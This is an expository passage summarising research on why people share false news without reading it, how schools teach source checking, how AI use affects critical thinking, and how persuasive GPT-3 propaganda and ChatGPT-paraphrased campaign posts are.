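In the experiments on recognising machine text, researchers gave people an article and asked them to judge it. Online, people scroll past dozens of headlines and open only a few of the articles. They cannot notice a contradiction or an invented expert in an article they never open, so a false story can spread without many people reading it closely enough to doubt it.

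### Payment by the click

Like content farms, most digital publishers depend mainly on advertising, so their income rises and falls with visits, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes. A new headline can bring in more visitors within minutes, but an hour spent checking a fact late in the article rarely does.

Checking also takes time, and a rival may publish first. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, traced the stories that French news media put online during 2013. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of them in under four minutes, which leaves almost no time for checking, and only about a third of the content was original. Outlets with original reporting tended to attract more readers, so copying was less profitable than its low cost might suggest. Still, many newsrooms already copied stories by hand, and content farms that rewrite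 articles by machine do the same thing more cheaply.

The largest set of headline experiments comes from Upworthy, an American website known in the early 2010s for clickbait, headlines that tease or exaggerate to get clicks. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site showed some of them to different visitors at random and recorded how many people clicked. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The headlines in each experiment led to the same story, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording.

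On average, 1.39 per cent of the people shown a headline clicked on it. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word (such as "wrong" or "awful") raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. These changes are relative, so if 100,000 people see a headline and about 1,390 click, one more negative word adds about 32 clicks. Changing the whole headline can matter far more. For one story about cannabis, 0.94 per cent of viewers clicked on the best of four headlines and 0.58 per cent on the worst, although some of that gap may be chance.

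The researchers had expected words linked with anger, fear and sadness to attract clicks, but only sad words did. Fearful words reduced clicks, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. Frightening stories could still attract clicks, because the software matched single words against a list and did not assess a headline's meaning. A headline announcing that banknotes will disappear, like the one the French content farms used, can alarm people without containing a frightening word.

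Robertson and colleagues also point out that clicking is private, whereas sharing is public and lets people show others what they stand for. Fear and anger may therefore matter more for sharing, as earlier studies found. Negativity also increases sharing, according to the title of the study *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

### Sharing without opening

Many links that people share get no clicks. Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016), in *Social Clicks*, tracked links to the BBC, CNN, Fox News, The New York Times and The Huffington Post on Twitter for a month in the summer of 2015. They combined 2.8 million shares with click counts from bit.ly, a service that shortens web addresses, and estimated that 59 per cent of the links got no clicks on Twitter.

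That estimate includes a large correction. The researchers found the links in a 1 per cent sample of tweets, which mostly misses links that few people have posted. They therefore gave a link with s shares the weight

1 / (1 − 0.99ˢ)

A link shared once has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, so each one found is counted as 100 links. A link shared 100 times has a 63 per cent chance and is counted as about 1.6. Without this weighting, only 22 per cent of the links had no clicks.

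StatsChat's *Read me first?* (2018), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that hardly anyone had shared most of the unclicked links, which made up only 15 per cent of all shares. The data also do not show whether the person who posted a link had read the article. It is therefore wrong to cite the result, as people often do, as proof that 59 per cent of those who share news have not read it.

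*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million links that Facebook users posted publicly between 2017 and 2020. About 75 per cent of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link first. People were more likely to share political links without opening them, especially when the content was extreme or matched their own views.

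Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated 2,969 of the links false. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, users shared these more than 41 million times without clicking, or about 14,000 times per link. Conservatives accounted for 77 per cent of those shares and liberals for 14 per cent. But up to 82 per cent of the false links came from conservative sites, so conservatives also had many more false stories that suited their views.

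The 75 per cent figure also has limits. It covers only links shared more than 100 times. Facebook supplied totals for each link, not records of individual users, and Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, notes that some people may have been resharing a story they already knew. Someone who reads an article on a newspaper's own site and then posts it may also count as not having clicked. But a click doesn't prove that anyone read the article. Facebook considered the problem real enough to test a prompt that, as NDTV reported, encouraged people to open an article before sharing it.

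If people share a false story without opening it, the quality of the article hardly matters, and anyone can invent a headline without a language model. A propagandist may be satisfied if people see the headline, and needs the article mainly to convince the minority who click. A content farm needs people to visit its site, but an unread share still helps it because more people see the link.

### What headlines and previews leave behind

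A headline can mislead even people who read the whole article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, gave people accurate articles under headlines that stressed a secondary point. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly over the past year but fallen over the past decade, and the misleading version of its headline mentioned only the rise.

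With factual articles like this one, a misleading headline made the details harder to remember, but readers still drew sensible conclusions. With opinion pieces, the headline also affected their conclusions. One piece quoted an expert who considered genetically modified food safe, but readers who saw it under a headline about health risks expected more harm from such food than the text justified. In a second experiment, a headline about one person influenced readers' impressions of someone else pictured with the article.

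Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations. The headline leads readers to interpret what follows in a particular way, and readers then find it hard to revise a first impression. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* links the first explanation to the "advance organizer effect", in which material people see beforehand shapes how they take in the rest. Opening an article therefore only partly helps, and a content farm can mislead people with a real newspaper's text by changing only the headline.

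Previews, which are the headline and few lines of text that accompany a link, have a different effect. *A little bit of knowledge* (Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux, 2019) compared people who read a Washington Post article about the safety of genetically modified food with people who saw only a preview of it in a Facebook feed and people who saw neither. According to *People think they know more than they do with Facebook article previews*, 320 people were in the group that read the article.

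The people who saw only previews learned something, which Anspach and colleagues consider good news. But they also overestimated how much they knew, particularly those with a high "need for affect", a motivation to experience strong emotions. Such people tend to form strong opinions. Someone who feels well informed also has less reason to open the article or look for another source, though the experiment did not follow people long enough to test whether they do so less often.

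### AI summaries and chatbots

Search engines now often show a short answer above the links. Google introduced its version, AI Overviews, in 2024. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of American adults say they read such summaries.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults to find out what people do next. In April, they repeated the participants' 68,879 distinct Google searches, and 18 per cent produced a summary.

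| What people did after a search | With AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People may click less when Google shows a summary because of the summary itself or because of what they were searching for. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 60 per cent of searches beginning with a question word produced a summary, and a short factual question may not need a click anyway. Chapekis and colleagues still found fewer clicks on searches with a summary after allowing for the length and form of the search, but they could not rule out other causes.

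A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension. For one group, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up. When a search triggered a summary, people who could see it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 among people whose summaries were hidden. A third group used Google's conversational search instead, but many dropped out.

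Summaries appeared for about 42 per cent of searches and reduced visits to other websites by roughly ten per 100 searches. The groups with and without summaries were equally satisfied with their searches, so people apparently missed neither the summaries nor the articles.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association, in which visits from Google Search to well-known publishers fell by a median of 10 per cent from a year earlier over eight weeks in mid-2025. Content farms that depend on search presumably lose visits too. The effect on readers is harder to judge. The typical summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, and a reader who stops there never sees the site that supplied the information, where an odd byline or a crowd of advertisements might have raised doubts. But skipping the click does no harm if the summary draws on a better source than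 the page the reader would have opened.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people across its markets used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent called them their main source. Use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17 per cent.

In 27 of those markets, 4 per cent of all respondents said that they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search and 17 per cent for social media. These percentages include people who never use the service in question. Only 9 per cent of respondents in these markets used chatbots for news, so the 4 per cent amounts to roughly two-fifths to half of those users. These are self-reports, and respondents may exaggerate. Still, chatbot users who click through are more likely than search or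 social media users to say that they want to verify the news or learn about its source, and a third of chatbot news users say they have asked a chatbot whether a source is reliable.

### Inattention and partisanship

A headline alone is often enough to arouse suspicion, so not opening the link doesn't explain why people share false claims. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people often share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy at that moment. On social media, they are thinking about other things, such as whether a post will amuse or please their friends.

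Their main evidence comes from Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. About 1,000 Americans saw 36 political headlines, half true and half false. The researchers asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a headline's truth and its fit with the participant's politics each changed the share who said yes.

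| Question | True instead of false | Suits the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | +55.9 | +10.1 |
| Would you share it? | +5.9 | +19.3 |

People could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, but hardly used this ability when deciding what to share. One false headline claimed that the authorities had arrested more than 500 members of a "migrant caravan" with suicide vests. Only 16 per cent of Republicans thought it accurate, but 51 per cent would have considered sharing it.

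A later experiment in the same paper estimated how much inattention contributes to the sharing of false headlines. One group had to rate each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. For every 100 false headlines that people would ordinarily share, this group shared about 49, of which they had rated 33 as accurate and 16 as inaccurate. Pennycook and colleagues therefore attributed about half of false sharing to inattention, a third to mistaken belief and a sixth to deliberate choice.

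The last portion may be an underestimate, because few people like to tell a researcher that they would share a headline they have just called false. The answers were also about hypothetical sharing. Researchers have since tested whether a simple reminder about accuracy changes what people share.

The rival account is that people share political falsehoods to help their side. The table gives this some support, since political fit influenced sharing more than three times as much as truth did. In *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter*, Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users and matched each person's answers to what they had actually tweeted. People who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share fake news, and they chose stories that made those opponents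 look bad. They also shared accurate news from established outlets for the same purpose, so a story's usefulness seems to have mattered more to them than its truth.

Both accounts could explain why, in Facebook's data, people shared links without opening them more often when the content matched their politics. They may not have stopped to think, or the headline may have already served their purpose. Either way, sharing a story is poor evidence of believing it, as the caravan headline shows.

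### Old habits and heavy sharers

People skimmed the news long before social media existed. Newspapers traditionally put the main facts first because editors expected many readers to stop early. In 2007 the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, published *EyeTrack07*, which recorded the eye movements of about 600 people as they read the news. Once they had chosen a story, participants read 77 per cent of its text online, 62 per cent in broadsheet newspapers and 57 per cent in tabloids. The result does not support the idea that the web made people stop reading, although the participants knew researchers were observing them and most people did not yet read news on phones.

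People who skimmed the headlines in a newspaper knew which newspaper they were reading, and its editors had chosen all of them. A social media feed puts headlines from a newspaper and a content farm side by side in the same format. Skimming may be no more common than before, but people who skim now see headlines from publishers they know nothing about.

Most people also share no false news. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) found that 8.5 per cent of the Americans whose Facebook activity it examined had shared a link to a fake news site around the 2016 election. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3 per cent, posted 80 per cent of the group's links to fake news sites. About one in twenty of the voters followed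 at least one of these accounts, which seemed to belong to real people who repeatedly retweeted by hand.

This concentration affects the argument about why people share false stories. A survey experiment gives each participant equal weight, so its results describe a typical user, who may well share a false story in a careless moment. But typical users account for few of the shares. Somebody who posts such links every day is unlikely to do so only because they keep forgetting to consider accuracy, and partisanship is a more plausible explanation.

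Habit may also lead people to share false headlines. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, found that the 15 per cent of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the false headlines shared in their experiments. These participants also shared headlines that conflicted with their own politics, which partisan motives can't easily explain. The researchers blame platforms for rewarding frequent posting with likes and followers, which teaches people to share almost automatically.

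## What schools teach about judging online information

A reader who sees an unfamiliar publisher in a feed can often find out in a minute or two who runs it, but few people look. Some critics blame schools, arguing that teachers reward writing that sounds right and train pupils to read closely whatever text they are given. Teachers seldom ask pupils where the text came from, since the teachers chose it themselves.

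### Essays that sound right

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a sharp version of the complaint about fluent writing in *Better Babblers*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias that predates GPT-2. Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate. At the lowest order, a writer knows which words are common. At higher orders, the writer knows which word tends to follow another, then which word fits the previous two, and so on. The same applies to whole sentences and chapters. Very high-order correlations depend on "deep" knowledge, a structure of concepts that a list of common pairings can't capture.

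Hanson tries to teach that structure, but concludes that the median student mostly learns "a set of low order correlations" about which words to use, which go together and which combinations sound positive. Hanson reports that most students usually get an exam question wrong when its wording suggests an answer other than the right one. For instance, a student may assume that sellers bear the cost of a tax on sellers. According to standard economics, sellers pass part of it on in higher prices, and how much depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price.

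Hanson calls talk that relies on low-order correlations "babbling" and says ignorant audiences often mistake it for understanding. If teachers give babbling good marks, pupils have little reason to distrust it in an article.

The essay's evidence is eighteen years of marking students' work. Hanson gives no counts and no comparison with other teachers. Physics teachers have better data. Richard Hake, in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998), compared 62 introductory courses in which 6,542 students took a test of basic concepts before and after the teaching. Hake measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

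gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23, so a class that started at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 per cent. Courses with more discussion and immediate feedback averaged 0.48. These results support Hanson's complaint about what students usually learn, but they also suggest that the teaching method makes a large difference. Neither Hake nor Hanson looked at whether students check sources.

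### How American students judged real websites

In *Students’ Civic Online Reasoning*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave six tasks on judging online information to 3,446 students, a sample that matched the demographic profile of American high schools. The students had a live internet connection and wrote their answers in their own words. On four of the six tasks, nine in ten students got no credit.

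| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| decide whether an anonymous Facebook video is strong evidence of voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries | 52% said it was |
| tell news stories from advertisements on a news site's home page | two-thirds could not |
| investigate a website about climate science | 96% never learned of its ties to the fossil fuel industry |

Only three students found out that the video actually came from Russia, though a short search would have turned up articles saying so. Slides from a talk by Breakstone (2025) contrast these results with a quotation claiming that people now in their teens and twenties need no lessons in using the internet.

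Students judged the climate site by its appearance, domain ending, "About" page and amount of information, all of which a site's operator controls.

The video result is a little less bleak than the three successful searches suggest, because almost half of the students did not accept the video as strong evidence. Many must have had some doubt about it, even though they did not trace it. The test also had no consequences for the students, so some may not have tried hard. Breakstone and colleagues did not compare students who had received different kinds of teaching, so their results do not show that schools caused the students' failures.

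### Historians, students and fact-checkers

Strong students and professional scholars make similar mistakes. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites.

In one task, participants compared two pages about bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with more than 60,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a far smaller group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The names are easy to confuse, and both pages looked professional. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

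Most of the historians and students stayed on each page and read it carefully, which Wineburg and McGrew call vertical reading. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs and looked up the organisation. This is lateral reading, which means judging an unfamiliar site by reading about it in other sources. The fact-checkers read less of each page than the others and reached better conclusions in much less time.

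Many students, and even some historians, clicked on the first search result. The fact-checkers read the snippets and web addresses before choosing where to start, a habit Breakstone calls "click restraint" in an interview with the education podcast TeachLab.

The historians' results suggest that the problem is not just that schools fail to teach students to doubt sources. Historians question where documents come from for a living, but these historians lacked a quick way to investigate a source online. Close reading works well on archival documents, which are hard to forge and which the reader has background knowledge about. On a website, a close reader spends time on material that the operator has arranged to make a good impression.

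The study was small, with 45 people, and the fact-checkers may differ from the others in more than their reading method. Lateral reading also depends on others having written about the site. That works for a pressure group founded in 2002, but a search may find nothing about a content farm that went online last week. Finding no trace of a supposedly established newspaper is still a reason to doubt it, though real local papers and small blogs may leave few traces too.

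### Why checklists fail

Many schools and libraries teach pupils to judge a website with a list of questions. The best known is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose), which a librarian at California State University, Chico, devised in 2004. Pupils ask, for example, when the page was last updated, whether it names an author with credentials or has spelling mistakes, and what its domain ending is.

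Some of these questions would send a careful pupil to other sources, but it is easy to answer most of them from the page itself. How much such an answer is worth depends on how often genuine and fake sites show the same sign:

odds that the site is genuine, after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of genuine sites with the sign / share of fake sites with the sign)

Suppose that a reader starts with even odds that a site is genuine, and that 90 per cent of genuine sites but only 30 per cent of fakes give their authors a biography. Finding a biography then raises the odds to three to one. If fakes start to include biographies as often as genuine sites do, finding one leaves the odds even. Adding more questions of the same kind does not help, because each answer also leaves the odds unchanged.

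Language models have made many of the features on the checklist less useful for telling reliable sites from fake ones. They make few spelling mistakes and can write an author biography for a fraction of a cent. Brown Brothers Media invented experts with credentials, AutoBait's operators bought domains with a history, and the International Burke Institute listed real scholars without their consent. Anyone can register a .org address. A pupil who uses the checklist on a well-made fake site may therefore trust it more than one who never checked. What other people have written about a site is harder to fake, because the operator would have to plant it on other sites.

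### What pupils say they learned

The widest evidence on schools comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run every few years by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For one question in the 2018 round, according to Cheney of the National Center on Education and the Economy, pupils read a blog post that referred to a book review, then sorted statements from the review into facts and opinions. The average for OECD countries was 47 per cent correct.

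Quartz's *Only 9% of 15-year-olds can tell the difference between fact and opinion* reports much lower figures, 13.5 per cent for the United States and 11.5 per cent for the United Kingdom. These are the shares of pupils who reached the top two levels of the whole reading scale, where readers can distinguish fact from opinion in complex texts using indirect clues. The 47 per cent comes from a single question. Neither the scale nor the question measures whether pupils can recognise fake news. For example, "Banknotes will disappear in October" is a factual claim, and a pupil can correctly label it as one without knowing whether it is true.

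Pupils also reported what their schools had taught them. The OECD averages appear in OECD's *Skills and attitudes for new information landscapes* (2023).

| Subject taught at some point in school | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| consequences of posting information publicly | 76% |
| how to decide whether to trust information from the internet | 69% |
| how to detect whether information is subjective or biased | 54% |
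| how to detect phishing or spam emails | 41% |

So at least some schools teach the subject, but PISA did not ask what the lessons contained. A pupil who had once filled in a checklist could truthfully answer yes to the second question.

OECD's *Social challenges* (2021) states that pupils who learned to detect bias are more likely to tell fact from opinion. This is based on a comparison between countries in Schleicher's slides (2021), in *21st-century Readers*. The share of pupils who reported such lessons accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in countries' results on the fact-or-opinion question. Countries that teach the subject may differ in many other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than a trial would give.

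PISA also supplies its own texts, so it cannot test whether pupils would leave a page to check it. It does record whether they move between the pages provided, and better readers seem more willing to do so. In 2018, 34 per cent of pupils at Level 2, the baseline in reading, never moved between pages, compared with 10 per cent at the highest level.

The 2025 round, published in September 2026, covered attitudes to checking. Schleicher (2026) reports in *PISA 2025* that 83 per cent of pupils in OECD countries agree that people should check information against other reliable sources before accepting it. The OECD sorted pupils by whether they check sources and whether they trust scientific evidence over common sense. Forty-six per cent do both, 37 per cent check but rely on common sense, 11 per cent trust science without checking, and 5 per cent do neither. The OECD concludes that over half of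 pupils may be vulnerable to misinformation.

That conclusion goes further than the data. A pupil who checks several sources and also values common sense may be well protected. But pupils can easily agree that people should check sources without doing it themselves, and almost none of the American students with internet access traced the Russian video. In earlier PISA results cited by Becker (2025), an average of 72 per cent of pupils said they compare sources, but only 51 per cent felt able to evaluate what they found.

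### Whether judgement is getting worse

Teenagers' reading skill has declined, with the average PISA score falling from 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, according to Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026). Between 2018 and 2025, scores dropped in 56 of the 74 education systems with comparable data. The OECD often equates 20 points with a year of schooling, but its *Student performance in PISA 2025* warns against using one rate everywhere. It estimates that reading scores rise by 34 points a year in Scotland and 12 in the United States.

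Pupils had the most trouble with long texts. The share of "hasty readers", who answer simple reading questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. The OECD's detailed analysis shows that the skills that matter most for judging information, such as evaluating a text and comparing sources, fell fastest between 2018 and 2022. Over the whole period to 2025, the decline was more even across types of task, although the OECD's summary emphasises the loss of those skills.

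Pupils also reported making less effort on the 2025 test, so their scores may have fallen even if they could read as well as before. The OECD found some evidence against this explanation. The decline was usually at least as large among pupils who took the reading test first, when they were fresh, as among those who took it second. Giving the same answer to every item in a set of contradictory questionnaire statements is a sign of not paying attention, and fewer pupils did this than before.

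Scores fell most among pupils from better-off families, by 20 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 4 points among disadvantaged pupils. A shortage of money or books is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The OECD suggests other possible causes, including less reading for pleasure, more time on social networks and more absence from school, but cannot separate their effects. Most of the falls followed similar falls among children aged nine and ten, so part of the problem starts early.

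Adults have not done much better. The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills found that literacy had improved over about a decade in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or declined in most others. The average American literacy score fell from 271 in 2017 to 258 in 2023.

No comparable test of source checking goes back far enough to show whether people have become worse at it. Breakstone and colleagues' students did poorly in 2018 and 2019, before the recent decline in American reading scores. The American PISA average in reading was still 504 in 2022 and dropped 14 points only after that, as The Pulse of NH's *US students’ reading scores take a dive, new data shows* (2026) reports. It therefore seems more likely that few schools ever taught students to check sources than that schools used to teach it and stopped teaching it well.

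Evidence on older people also casts doubt on a simple story of decline. In the Facebook data that Guess, Nagler and Tucker collected around the 2016 election, users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as those aged 18 to 29. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for education and political views. Schooling before the web existed evidently did not prevent this.

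Older people may share more false news and still be better judges of headlines. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined data from 31 experiments with 11,561 American participants. Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones, while education made no significant difference. The education result fits the charge that schools do not teach the skill, since more schooling would probably help if they did. It may also reflect the test material, because recognising a false political headline often depends on having followed the news.

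### AI use and critical thinking

Hanson predicted that machines would learn to imitate weak student essays and that schools would struggle to stop students from using these machines. In PISA 2025, more than 40 per cent of pupils in ten education systems, including Macao and Viet Nam, said they used AI at least weekly to draft writing assignments. A fluent essay is now poor evidence that the student who submitted it knows even which words go together.

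Chatbots cannot have caused most of the long decline in reading. Reading scores in OECD countries fell by about 25 points between 2018 and 2025, and about 11 of those points were lost by the 2022 round, when pupils took nearly all the tests before ChatGPT's release. It is an open question whether AI is now making the decline worse.

Three widely reported studies from 2025 suggest that using AI tools might weaken critical thinking. In *AI Tools in Society*, Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found a strong negative correlation (−0.68) between using AI tools and critical thinking. Gerlich attributes this to cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a device. But the study surveyed people only once and relied heavily on self-reports. The correlation may also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

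Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in office and professional jobs for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Respondents reported less critical thinking if they trusted the AI more, and more critical thinking if they had greater confidence in their own abilities. They also said they were putting more of their effort into checking the AI's output, which is closer to source-checking than anything in Gerlich's survey. The study again relies on people's own reports of effort, and someone may think less about a task because the AI handles it reliably.

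In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, and measured their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and after the first session 15 of its 18 members could not quote correctly from their own essays, compared with two in each of the other groups. People naturally remember less of a text they did not compose. The experiment does not show lasting damage, and only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched methods.

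Randomised trials that later test people without AI give firmer evidence of how AI affects learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

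Both trials studied learning in mathematics or programming, and neither tested whether people check a claim. But they suggest that the effect depends on whether a person uses AI to avoid the work or to understand it.

The PISA figures are consistent with that, though they come from a survey. Pupils who used chatbots to summarise texts, do research or draft assignments scored about 20 points lower in science than pupils who did not. Those who used them weekly for general help with learning scored about the same as non-users. In Thailand and Macao, pupils who drafted with AI at least weekly scored more than 20 points higher than their classmates. Struggling pupils may turn to chatbots more often, so these gaps do not measure the effect of AI. Regular users who had learned at school to assess AI-generated information scored slightly higher than other pupils, but such lessons were more common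 among better-off pupils, who tend to score higher anyway.

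## Whether machine-written falsehoods change beliefs

A reader who doesn't check a false article won't necessarily believe it. To find out how often people do, researchers show an article to some of them and not to others, then compare their opinions. In these experiments, machine-written propaganda is about as persuasive as propaganda written by humans, at least right after people read it. Researchers who think the alarm about AI is exaggerated mostly accept these results but doubt that many people will read the articles.

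### Propaganda by people and by GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, began with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run for Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. For each article, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, and had it write three new articles on the same subject, 18 in all.

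In December 2021, 8,221 American adults answered the survey. Each rated the main claims of four of the six original articles without reading about those subjects. They then read an article on each of the other two subjects and rated the main claims on those subjects. The researchers had assigned the subjects at random, so they could compare people who had read about a subject with similar people who had not.

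| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| no article | 24.4% |
| original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, prompts improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, improved prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

Reading one of GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 points on average, and the effect was similar across political and demographic groups. Without the two articles that failed to make the intended claim, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the propagandists'. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the effect as 21.2 points, which matches the result without those two articles. The 52.7 per cent figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best articles by their results in the same survey, and some may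 have done well by chance.

These effects are large, but the survey showed people an article and asked about it straight afterwards. Online, most of them would never have opened it. Suppose that 100,000 people see a link to one of GPT-3's articles and 1.39 per cent click on it, the average in Upworthy's headline tests. If the 1,390 who open it react like the people in the survey, about 265 more people will agree with the claim. This estimate leaves out any effect the headline alone may have on the other 98,610.

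The survey did not measure how long the effect lasted. At the end, the researchers told participants that the articles came from propagandists, which was ethical but ruled out a fair follow-up test weeks later. Some people may simply have repeated what they had just read. Of those who read the originals, 47.4 per cent agreed with the claim, but only 38.7 per cent found the article trustworthy. Some of the claims were also debatable rather than false, so agreeing with one was not always a mistake.

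Goldstein and colleagues think their estimates may be too low. Newer models write better than GPT-3, and a real campaign could show people many articles that make the same point.

### One message in many wordings

Repetition matters because people tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to understand, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, since a claim may be familiar because several reliable sources have made it, but the effect also occurs when one source repeats itself.

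Propagandists have long posted the same message from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. Readers can recognise identical posts as a campaign, but a language model can reword the message each time. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether rewording makes the message more persuasive. They took copied tweets from two American campaigns, one about a supposedly stolen election in 2020 and one about a supposedly planned pandemic, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them.

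The researchers showed each of 1,200 Americans a set of copied, paraphrased or control posts. In the copied and paraphrased sets, seven out of ten posts carried the campaign's message. Neither copying nor paraphrasing significantly increased belief in the exact claim, a related claim or the campaign's broader story.

Compared with the control group, people who saw the paraphrases thought the broader story had more public support. The copies had no significant effect on this perception, but the difference between copies and paraphrases was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that paraphrases have a larger effect. Only the copied posts made people less willing to share the message. The paraphrases increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

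The experiment may have understated the effect of repetition. Most participants already disbelieved the claims, which they rated at about 2.5 on a six-point scale. The illusory truth effect is strongest when people are unsure, and stronger when the repetitions are spread over time. Repeating a claim about an unfamiliar, invented event over several weeks would be a better test.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that the effect is very important outside the laboratory. They cite experiments in which it disappeared when people did not trust the source. In another study, repeating false statements by Donald Trump increased belief among Republicans but reduced it among Democrats. They also cite a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. This result is good evidence about elections,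 in which voters already know the candidates and hear from both sides, but weaker evidence about obscure claims that nobody has contradicted.

### Newer models, articles and conversations

GPT-3 is now an old model, and researchers have tested newer ones with fixed texts and in conversations, where a chatbot can answer a person's objections. Content farms and fake news sites publish fixed texts, so results from conversations are weak evidence of their effects.

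For fixed texts, the broadest evidence comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based research group that pooled 60 results from 24 publications. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that people have become more suspicious of AI-generated images but more inclined to believe machine-written text, and that they now often find false machine-written text more accurate than true information. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes the finding more cautiously, as higher accuracy and credibility ratings for AI-generated text in more recent studies.

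Such ratings are not the same as a change of opinion. Newer studies may also differ from older ones in their topics and participants, so better models may not explain the whole trend. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that most of the experiments took place under controlled conditions in the United States or Western Europe.

Telling people that a machine wrote the text doesn't seem to protect them. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading AI-generated article influenced their reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

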